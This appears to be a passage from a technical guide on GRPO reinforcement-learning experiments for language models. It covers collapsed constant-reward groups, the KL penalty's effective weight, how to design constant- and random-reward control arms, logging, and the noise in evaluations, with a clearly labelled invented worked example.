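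In some runs, the share of constant-reward training grows over time. Yu and colleagues found collapsed groups in 53.6% of steps early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained models to operate phone apps and saw the share of advantages between −0.01 and 0.01 rise from 14% to 48%. They attribute the rise to the policy becoming more deterministic, so that its rollouts for one prompt increasingly succeed or fail together. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reports a falling share of all-wrong groups, but the total share of collapsed groups can still rise if all-right groups increase faster than all-wrong groups decline.

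The run that Yu and colleagues logged probably had only one group per step. Its 9,922 collapsed steps contained about 46 million tokens, or roughly 4,600 per step, which would be about 580 per response in a single group of eight. If each step did have only one group, 59% of the steps were entirely constant-reward, and only the KL penalty and the optimizer could move the weights in those steps.

### Does a high collapse rate predict a worse model?

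He and colleagues compared 245 runs that differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. They averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was −0.785, and the fitted line was

$$\text{final accuracy}=51.4-29.6\times\mathrm{ACR}.$$

A run that starts with an ACR of 0.6 would finish about 12 points below one that starts at 0.2. Early ACR accounts for 62% of the variance in final accuracy across these runs.

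The ACR is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much damage collapse does. A small model fails more problems, so it has more all-wrong groups and a lower final score even if collapse does no harm. When He and colleagues varied the temperature instead, the ACR fell steadily from 46% at 0.1 to 8% at 1.0, while accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation, −0.86, between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. But a model that fails every attempt at many problems is necessarily weaker, so some correlation was almost inevitable.

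### Collapsed groups give the KL penalty more weight

Suppose a share $f$ of the groups in a batch has collapsed. Let $g$ be the average reward gradient of the mixed groups and $k$ the average gradient of the KL penalty over all groups. If the program averages the loss over all groups, the update follows

$$(1-f)\,g-\beta k=(1-f)\Big(g-\frac{\beta}{1-f}\,k\Big).$$

Collapsed groups shrink the average reward gradient but not the KL gradient. If a fraction $f$ of groups collapse, the update has the same direction as if every group were mixed and the KL weight were $\beta/(1-f)$. The relative weight of the KL penalty rises by a factor of 1.4 at $f=0.28$, 1.8 at $f=0.45$ and 2.4 at $f=0.59$. An entropy bonus gains weight by the same factor. If the loss weights all tokens equally, $f$ is the share of tokens in collapsed groups.

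The factor $1-f$ in front also makes the whole update smaller, but AdamW largely undoes that. It doesn't undo the shift between reward and penalty. As $f$ changes during training, the effective KL weight changes with it, although the setting in the configuration file stays the same. (He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing of the kind happened in their runs.)

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, point out this side effect and suspect that it makes training less stable, so they keep only groups with nonzero advantages. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) excludes collapsed groups from the average, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects mixed groups in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. All three approaches restore the relative weight to $\beta$, but any penalty then acts only on prompts with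 mixed results.

Little direct evidence shows how much the KL term's extra weight matters. A Manning textbook chapter lists instability under collapsed rewards as a drawback of the KL term, but only in a one-line summary. In the AVSPO experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 65.0% on MATH-500 with collapsed groups kept and 67.1% with them dropped, over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3. The difference may be chance, and a change in KL weight can't explain it because those runs had no KL penalty.

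The drift in a constant-reward control, multiplied by $f$, does not estimate what the regularizers did in the treatment arm, because the collapsed groups in that arm are not a small copy of the control. In a control that starts at its reference model, a k3 penalty has no drift to correct. In the treatment arm, once the mixed groups have moved the policy, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference on every prompt, including those where the group has collapsed and no reward gradient opposes the pull. The collapsed groups also come mostly from the easiest and hardest prompts, whereas the control has zero advantages on all prompts.

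### A task the model never solves

If the model never succeeds, $f$ is 1 and the whole run is a constant-reward run. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* studied this case with a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches of ten nodes each lead away from a center. The model is given a list of connected pairs of nodes and must write out the path from the center to the end of one branch. It earns 1 for the right path and 0 otherwise.

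The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO, using five rollouts per prompt and a KL weight of 0.001, for up to 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, but success stayed at zero. The same algorithm learned the task on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20% success, so a broken implementation probably didn't cause the failure.

They also tried methods designed to extract more from sparse rewards. VinePPO scores each step of a solution by how much it changes the success rate of further rollouts from that point. Since none of those rollouts succeeded either, every step got a score of zero. Another method scored the steps with a second, stronger model, which produced nonzero advantages about half the time. The policy still failed the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

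Changing the data worked. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned those first and eventually solved the large graphs too. The groups for the large graphs had collapsed at the start, but all prompts share one set of weights, so updates from the easier groups could change the model's answers to the harder problems.

Much easier graphs didn't help. With five branches of two nodes, or two branches of five, the average reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Nearly all groups must then have collapsed, some at a reward of 1 and the others at 0. A researcher who saw only the average could easily have thought the run still had plenty of signal.

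As a control, the zero-reward run has the same weakness as the γ = 0 run of Shao, Li and colleagues. The paper states that zero gradients leave the parameters unchanged, but its only evidence is success rates, and a model whose parameters had drifted could also have kept failing. It doesn't report the weights, KL divergence or response lengths of the Dr. GRPO run.

A very low success rate doesn't by itself turn an ordinary run into a constant-reward run. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts still produces a few mixed groups, and in the random-reward run at γ = 0.001, a few such groups were enough to change the model.

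### A format reward that nearly every response earns

Many recipes add a reward for putting the answer in a required format. Models learn the format quickly, and the reward then becomes almost constant. If 96% of responses have the right format, all the responses have it in about 85% of groups of four. The format reward cancels in those groups when GRPO subtracts the group mean. As long as correctness still varies, only the format part of the run is close to constant-reward training.

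An undated post on Hugging Face's forum, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, describes such a case in training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a laptop-scale setup, with four responses per prompt and updates only to a small set of added weights. The format reward rose quickly and then stuck at about 0.96, although supervised fine-tuning on examples brought the same model to almost 100%. The post conjectures that once all four responses have the right format, only the KL penalty still affects the format. The penalty would then pull the model back towards the base model, which didn't use the format, until some responses fail and the reward corrects them again.

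A rough calculation suggests that this is possible at some KL weights. It treats the format as a single choice between two options, like the "yes" and "no" policy, and assumes that the reference model never chooses it. If a share $m$ of the responses in a group has the format, GRPO pushes towards the format with strength $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.43 when one response in four lacks it. At a format rate of 96%, most groups give no push, and the average is about 0.066. A k3 penalty pulls the other way with an average strength of $0.96\beta$, so the two balance at $\beta\approx0.07$. They balance at a format rate of about 97.7% with $\beta=0.04$, the value in the original GRPO paper, and at 99.9% with $\beta=0.001$.

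The calculation predicts a steady level just below 100%, which would look the same in an average as the back-and-forth the author suspects. It ignores the reward for correctness, and the post gives neither the KL weight nor any measurement of the divergence. Other causes are possible, such as responses reaching the length limit before completing the format. The post reports no test of the conjecture, but one could repeat the run with $\beta=0$. If the KL penalty is responsible, the format rate should rise above 96%.

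## How should a constant-reward arm be run and read?

A constant-reward arm should differ from the treatment arm only in the line of code that overwrites the rewards. Both arms need the same starting checkpoint, prompts, group size, sampling settings, learning-rate schedule, regularizers and number of optimizer steps. Shao and colleagues followed this rule when they compared rewards. Mao and colleagues departed from it slightly by giving the reference term a weight of 0 in their correct-answer runs and 0.01 in their random-reward runs. They acknowledge that this changes two settings at once. Because the term is k1 in the loss, it adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model, so it may explain some of the spread among their random-reward runs. A constant-reward arm with the weight at 0.01 could have shown the term's effect by itself.

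### Replacing the final reward

The program should overwrite the reward with the constant after adding every bonus and penalty, just before it computes the advantages. A researcher who fixes only the correctness score at 1 still trains the model on any format bonus or length penalty, because a component with the same value for every response cancels out of the GRPO advantage, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves.

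The constant can be 0 or 1, but 1 is the better choice for a single run because it also exposes software that fails to subtract the group mean. Short runs with both values are better still, since they should end with identical weights. (Some setups, such as the fixed baselines of Rahman and colleagues, give a learning signal under one constant or the other and need a different control.)

The program can still compute and log the real reward to show whether the model's success on the training problems drifts. Mao and colleagues prove that this logging leaves training unchanged as long as it doesn't affect the updates, the schedule, or the random numbers. A reward checker that draws from the same random-number generator as the sampler would violate this condition. Their proof is about random rewards but covers a constant reward as a special case.

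Some programs use the real reward or the policy's behavior to choose prompts or adjust the KL weight during the run. The researcher can record those choices in the treatment arm and replay them step by step in the control arm. Filters that discard equal-reward groups have to be off in both arms.

Such filters also change how often a regularizer acts. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) points out that the KL penalty acts once per optimizer step, however many responses the program generated to fill that step. With groups of eight and a rewarded behavior that appears in one response in 1,000, only about one group in 125 has mixed rewards. A run with the filter then takes about 1/125 as many steps for the same number of responses, so the penalty acts that much less often. Two arms should therefore run for the same number of optimizer steps, and the log should also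 record the number of responses.

### The order of the runs

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then measures changes of known strength before trusting the instrument. This routine, borrowed from laboratory measurement, also suits a constant-reward control.

1. Evaluate the untrained model twice. The gap between the two evaluations is noise.
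2. Train with a constant reward and every regularizer off. The weights should not change, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay.
3. Repeat that run with a planted fault. At step 50, give one response in one group a reward of 0 instead of 1.
4. Train with a constant reward and the treatment arm's regularizers on.
5. Train with random rewards and the same regularizers.
6. Train on the reward under study.

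In a group of eight, the planted fault produces one advantage of −2.65 and seven of +0.38. If the log shows nothing at step 50, a clean log in the other runs is little evidence that they have no fault. The fault-free run comes before the one with regularizers because any movement in it has few possible causes, and a researcher can usually find the cause by reading the loss function.

The researcher should also write down in advance how to interpret each outcome. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) did this after a probe of a trained network's internal state performed no better than chance, which either a weak optimizer or a sparse reward could have caused. Before running the stronger optimizer, the researchers specified a grid of two optimizers and two ways of assigning credit, with five seeds per cell, and wrote down which result would support which explanation. For a study of response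 length, a rule might be to attribute an increase in length to the reward only if the constant-reward arm shows less than a tenth of that increase.

### What to record

The table lists the measurements from most to least sensitive, with the result to expect in exact arithmetic when all regularizers are off.

| Measurement | Expected result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute advantage | 0 at every step | loss terms without an advantage |
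| Gradient norm, before clipping | 0 at every step | weight decay, leftover momentum |
| Largest weight difference from the start | 0, or the known shrinkage | whether the change affects the text |
| KL divergence from the start, on fixed text | 0 without weight decay | changes on other kinds of text |
| Entropy, on the same text | as at the start | probability that moves between tokens |
| Mean response length | as at the start, within noise | changes in content |
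| Benchmark accuracy | as at the start, within noise | changes that cancel across questions |

The maximum advantage is more useful than the average. If the planted fault affects one group out of 64, the average absolute advantage in that batch is only 0.01, while the maximum is 2.65. Hugging Face's description of TRL's standard log lists the share of samples whose group's rewards are all equal, which should be 1, and the standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch, which should be 0. It doesn't list the maximum advantage or the change in the weights, so the researcher has to add both.

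The log needs enough digits to distinguish a small gradient norm from zero. In a model with seven billion weights, a gradient of $10^{-9}$ on every weight gives a norm of about 0.00008, which appears as 0.000 in a log with three decimals. AdamW with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ would still take 9% of a full step.

The weight difference is the only entry that captures the cumulative effect of the whole run. The program should compute it on the float32 master weights, which preserve small changes, and again on the bf16 copies, which generate the text. Many runs train only a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. $B$ usually starts at zero, so its final norm directly measures how far it moved.

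KL divergence on fixed text measures how far the model's predictions have moved. Before training, the researcher saves a few hundred responses from the starting model. At each checkpoint, the program runs both models over this text and computes

$$D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $s_t$ is the text before position $t$, $T$ is the number of positions and $a$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum over the vocabulary removes sampling noise, so two identical models give zero if the program runs both through the same code with the same batches. TRL's own KL figure is a poor substitute. It disappears when $\beta=0$, and it comes from responses that the current model generates, so it mixes changes in the model's predictions with changes in the text. A second set of saved responses, from the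 end of the treatment arm, covers text that the starting model would rarely write.

Entropy is less sensitive because different distributions can have the same entropy. A policy that goes from 90% "yes" to 90% "no" has changed its answer almost completely, and its entropy is the same as before.

### Why accuracy is the weakest check

Accuracy reduces each response to right or wrong and averages over questions. If training makes a model fail 40 of 500 questions that it used to get right, and get right 40 that it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same although 16% of its results have changed.

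It is also noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a larger population. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 2.2\text{ percentage points}$$

for a model that solves half of 500 problems. For the difference between two independent evaluations, it is $\sqrt2$ times as large, about 3.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 6.2 points either way. A constant-reward arm that had truly lost five points would show a statistically significant drop only about a third of the time.

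Comparing the two models question by question reduces the noise, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds on many benchmarks that the standard error of such a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score, here 2.2 points. Asking each question several times reduces it further. Wang separates the noise from which questions are on the benchmark from the noise in the answers that the model happens to sample. On MATH-500, the first is typically less than half the second. If it is exactly half, the two parts are 1 and 2 points, and eight answers per question bring the total down to

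$$\sqrt{1^2+\frac{2^2}{8}}\approx1.2\text{ points}.$$

More answers can't reduce the part due to the questions. (Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the model's behavior and can increase the noise from the choice of questions.)

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes sampling but doesn't make scores perfectly repeatable. Mao and colleagues tested the same untrained checkpoint on the same 200 questions and got 20.5% in one evaluation and 21.0% in another, a difference of one question.

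A flat training curve is less reassuring than it looks. Wang notes that every checkpoint on such a curve is tested on the same questions, so the fluctuations reflect only noise in the answers. Averaging neighboring checkpoints reduces that noise. In one of Wang's comparisons on a coding benchmark, averaging over five checkpoints raised the difference between two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. If the weights never change in a constant-reward run, all checkpoints are the same model, so a researcher can pool their results without hiding any change in the model.

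The weights can change a lot without a clear effect on accuracy, even when accuracy is measured precisely. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues with prompts of random tokens, the $B$ matrices ended with an average size of 2.30 when the prompt had no instruction and 2.10 when it kept the math instruction, yet none of the runs without the instruction gained much accuracy. The size of the change doesn't show its direction, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy in those runs could have concluded that training had done nothing.

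Kaplan found something similar outside RL. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice that included a known share of subtly harmful advice. When that share was three quarters or less, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, but measurements of its internal state changed steadily as the harmful share rose. When he turned reasoning off, the answers changed too. An accuracy test in one setting can therefore miss a change that would show up in another.

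When a test finds no difference, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. If the control scores 0.3 points above the untrained model with a standard error of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to +2.7. This result rules out a loss of more than about two points, but not a smaller one.

### An example with five arms

The results in this example are invented. A researcher trains a model with correct-answer rewards, groups of eight, a k3 penalty whose reference is the starting checkpoint, and a small entropy bonus. The treatment arm's responses have become 40% longer, and the researcher wants to know why. Each model answers 500 questions eight times. The standard error of a difference is 1.2 points for accuracy and 9 tokens for length.

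| Invented result | Untrained | Constant, no regularizers | Constant, with regularizers | Random | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute advantage | – | 0 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Relative change in weights | – | 0 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| KL from the start, fixed text | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.060 |
| Entropy, fixed text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mean length, tokens | 600 | 602 | 640 | 620 | 840 |
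| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

Each difference between neighboring columns estimates something else.

| Difference | What it estimates | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant without regularizers − untrained | software faults, optimizer effects, evaluation noise | +2 | +0.6 |
| Constant with regularizers − without | regularizers acting alone from the start | +38 | −2.0 |
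| Random − constant with regularizers | noise in the advantages, clipping, and the regularizers' response to both | −20 | +3.4 |
| Treatment − random | the link between rewards and responses | +220 | +16.0 |

Without regularizers, the weights didn't change, so the differences of 2 tokens and 0.6 points are evaluation noise. With regularizers, responses grew by 38 tokens, more than four standard errors, and entropy rose, which suggests the entropy bonus was the cause. The 2.0-point drop is less than two standard errors and could be chance.

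The random arm's gain of 3.4 points is nearly three standard errors, so this model is probably better than the constant-reward one. But the standard error only accounts for variation in the questions and sampled answers, not between training runs. In experiments by Oertell and colleagues, GRPO improved performance with one seed and reduced it with another. To show that random rewards usually help, the researcher would have to repeat the training with different seeds.

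Mao and colleagues treat each training seed as one observation, however many questions the benchmark has. They pair runs that share a seed, then flip the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination to see how often chance would produce a total as large as the one observed. If five seeds all agree, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six seeds. Detecting rare jumps takes even more. If none of eight random-reward runs jumps, the true jump rate could still be as high as 37%. In one of their conditions, four of eight runs jumped from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The constant-reward arm without regularizers needs hardly any repetition, because every seed should return the starting weights.

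In this example, most of the extra length comes from the reward's link to the responses. The fact that the four differences add up to 240 tokens doesn't show that regularizers caused 38 of them. The differences would add up to 240 whatever the causes were, because each column cancels in the sum.

### From pattern to cause

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tiny advantages, all with the same sign | rounding in the group mean |
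| Advantages equal to the constant | no baseline, or one response per group |
| Advantages of both signs | a bonus or penalty added after the overwrite, or a KL penalty in the reward |
| Advantages 0, gradient not 0, regularizers supposedly off | a loss term left on by default, such as load balancing |
| Gradient 0, weights changed | weight decay, leftover momentum, or comparison with the wrong checkpoint |
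| Weights identical, KL on fixed text not 0 | different number formats, kernels or batch sizes |
| Weights and KL unchanged, accuracy or length different | evaluation noise or different evaluation settings |
| Only k3 on, start at the reference, KL grows | the two models run through different code, or the software uses k1 |
| Entropy rises once regularizers are on | entropy bonus |
| Random arm moves, constant arm doesn't | noise in the advantages, possibly with clipping |
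| Constant arm with regularizers changes as much as the treatment arm | the change does not need the reward |

The researcher should read the table from the top and stop at the first pattern that applies. A nonzero advantage can produce every symptom listed below it, so explaining a shift in entropy is of little use until the advantages are exactly zero.

### Why the control can't simply be subtracted

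A regularizer's effect depends on the current policy, which the reward changes. A KL penalty has no gradient at the reference model, so a constant-reward arm whose policy stays there shows no effect from the penalty. In the treatment arm, the reward has moved the policy away from the reference model, and the penalty pulls it back at every step.

A constant-reward control can greatly understate the penalty's effect. Suppose the reward pushes the policy 1 unit per step away from the reference, and the penalty pulls it back by 1% of its current distance. After 500 steps, the policy is about 99 units away, compared with 500 without the penalty, so the penalty has prevented about 400 units of movement. The constant-reward arm stays at 0 with or without the penalty, so subtracting it from the treatment arm leaves 99 units and does not measure the movement that the penalty prevented.

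With an entropy bonus, the control can overstate or understate the bonus's push on the treatment arm. For the policy with two responses, if the treatment arm raises a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 while the control stays near 0.9, the push in the control is more than four times as strong as the push at 0.99. If the treatment arm raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 while the control stays at 0.5, the control shows no push.

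AdamW also distorts the comparison because it rescales gradients. Suppose the regularizer contributes a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ to some weight, while the reward's gradients fluctuate around $10^{-5}$. In the treatment arm, the regularizer moves the weight by about 1% of the learning rate per step. In the control, where the regularizer's gradient is the only one, it moves the weight by 91% of the learning rate per step (with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$). The control therefore overstates the regularizer's effect on this weight by a factor of about 90. The entropy bonus in the example is subject to the same distortion, so the estimate of 38 tokens may be far too high.

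One way to measure the regularizers' effect in the treatment arm is to train it again without them. Suppose this run, also invented, ends with 900-token responses. The regularizers then shortened responses by 60 tokens under the real reward, although they lengthened them by 38 under a constant one. Both numbers are correct, but only the first measures the regularizers' effect in the treatment arm.

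### Branching from a trained checkpoint

A full run without regularizers shows their total effect but not when or how they acted, and it may become unstable. A researcher can instead make the reward constant partway through training. They save the treatment arm at, say, step 250, including the optimizer's running averages, and continue from there in three branches.

| Branch | Reward | Regularizers | What moves the weights |
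|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | under study | on | everything |
| Constant | 1 | on | regularizers, leftover momentum, weight decay |
| Constant, bare | 1 | off | leftover momentum, weight decay |

The reference model has to remain the original one. If the program reloads it from the saved checkpoint, the distance becomes zero and the penalty vanishes again.

In the toy calculation, a constant-reward branch that starts 99 units from the reference moves back about 1 unit in its first step and 9 or 10 units in ten steps. The original control lacked this pull. The initial speed is the useful quantity, because a branch left to run returns all the way to the reference, and the 99 units it covers are again different from the 400 units that the penalty prevented.

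If the run keeps the optimizer's averages at the switch, AdamW's average of squared gradients still reflects the reward, so at first it scales the regularizer's steps as it did in the treatment arm. The leftover momentum also keeps moving the weights, but with PyTorch's default settings 99% of that movement is over within 44 steps, while the scale falls by only 7% in 150 steps. Steps 50 to 150 after the switch are therefore the best ones to read. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the scale halves in about 27 steps, before the momentum has faded, so there is no such window. The bare branch then helps to judge how much of the movement comes from momentum, though subtracting its movement gives only an approximation because AdamW's steps aren't additive.

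Mao and colleagues switched rewards partway through training to test whether an early push affects later training. Five runs used correct-answer rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450, and five others started with the correct-answer rewards inverted. Constant rewards after the switch would have isolated the effects of the reference term and the optimizer, without the new noise that random rewards add.

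A branch measures the regularizers' effect only near the checkpoint where it starts. That effect may be weak at step 100 and strong at step 400, so a few branches from different checkpoints are more informative than one long branch. As a branch trains, its policy also starts to generate different text, and the penalty acts on that text. Branches can't show where the treatment arm would have gone without regularizers from the beginning, so the full run without them is still necessary.

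### Noise needs its own arm

A constant reward produces no noise in the advantages, so neither the original control nor a branch can test whether such noise pushes the policy in a particular direction. Clipping is one way in which it might. Mao and colleagues derive another that needs no clipping. If random updates have an average of zero and covariance $C$, the expected change in a smooth measure of behavior $f$ after a step of size $\eta$ is approximately

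$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\; C\big),$$

which depends on how $f$ curves. Take the policy that says "yes" with probability 0.9 and move its weight $\theta$ up or down by 0.5 with equal chance. The probability becomes 0.937 or 0.845, and the average is 0.891. The updates cancel, but their effects on behavior do not. With a constant reward, $C$ is zero and so is this term.

The random-reward arm should have about as much noise as the treatment arm, but a fair coin usually gives it more. In groups of eight, 99% of coin-flip groups have mixed rewards, whereas in ordinary training a large share of groups have equal rewards. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) avoids this mismatch with a design in which one copy of a model earns rewards for its answers and a second, "yoked" copy receives the same sequence of rewards whatever it answers. For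 GRPO, the researcher can save the treatment arm's rewards for every group and assign them to the yoked arm's responses to the same prompt. Both arms then have the same share of equal-reward groups and the same sizes of advantages.

The program should first shuffle the rewards within each group, because if both arms start from the same checkpoint with the same seed, their first responses are identical and unshuffled rewards would be the correct ones. The yoked copies in that study also lost 0.2 reward whenever they gave a particular answer at the first turn, so part of their reward still depended on what they did. That penalty suited a study of control over rewards, but a null arm has to leave out such penalties.
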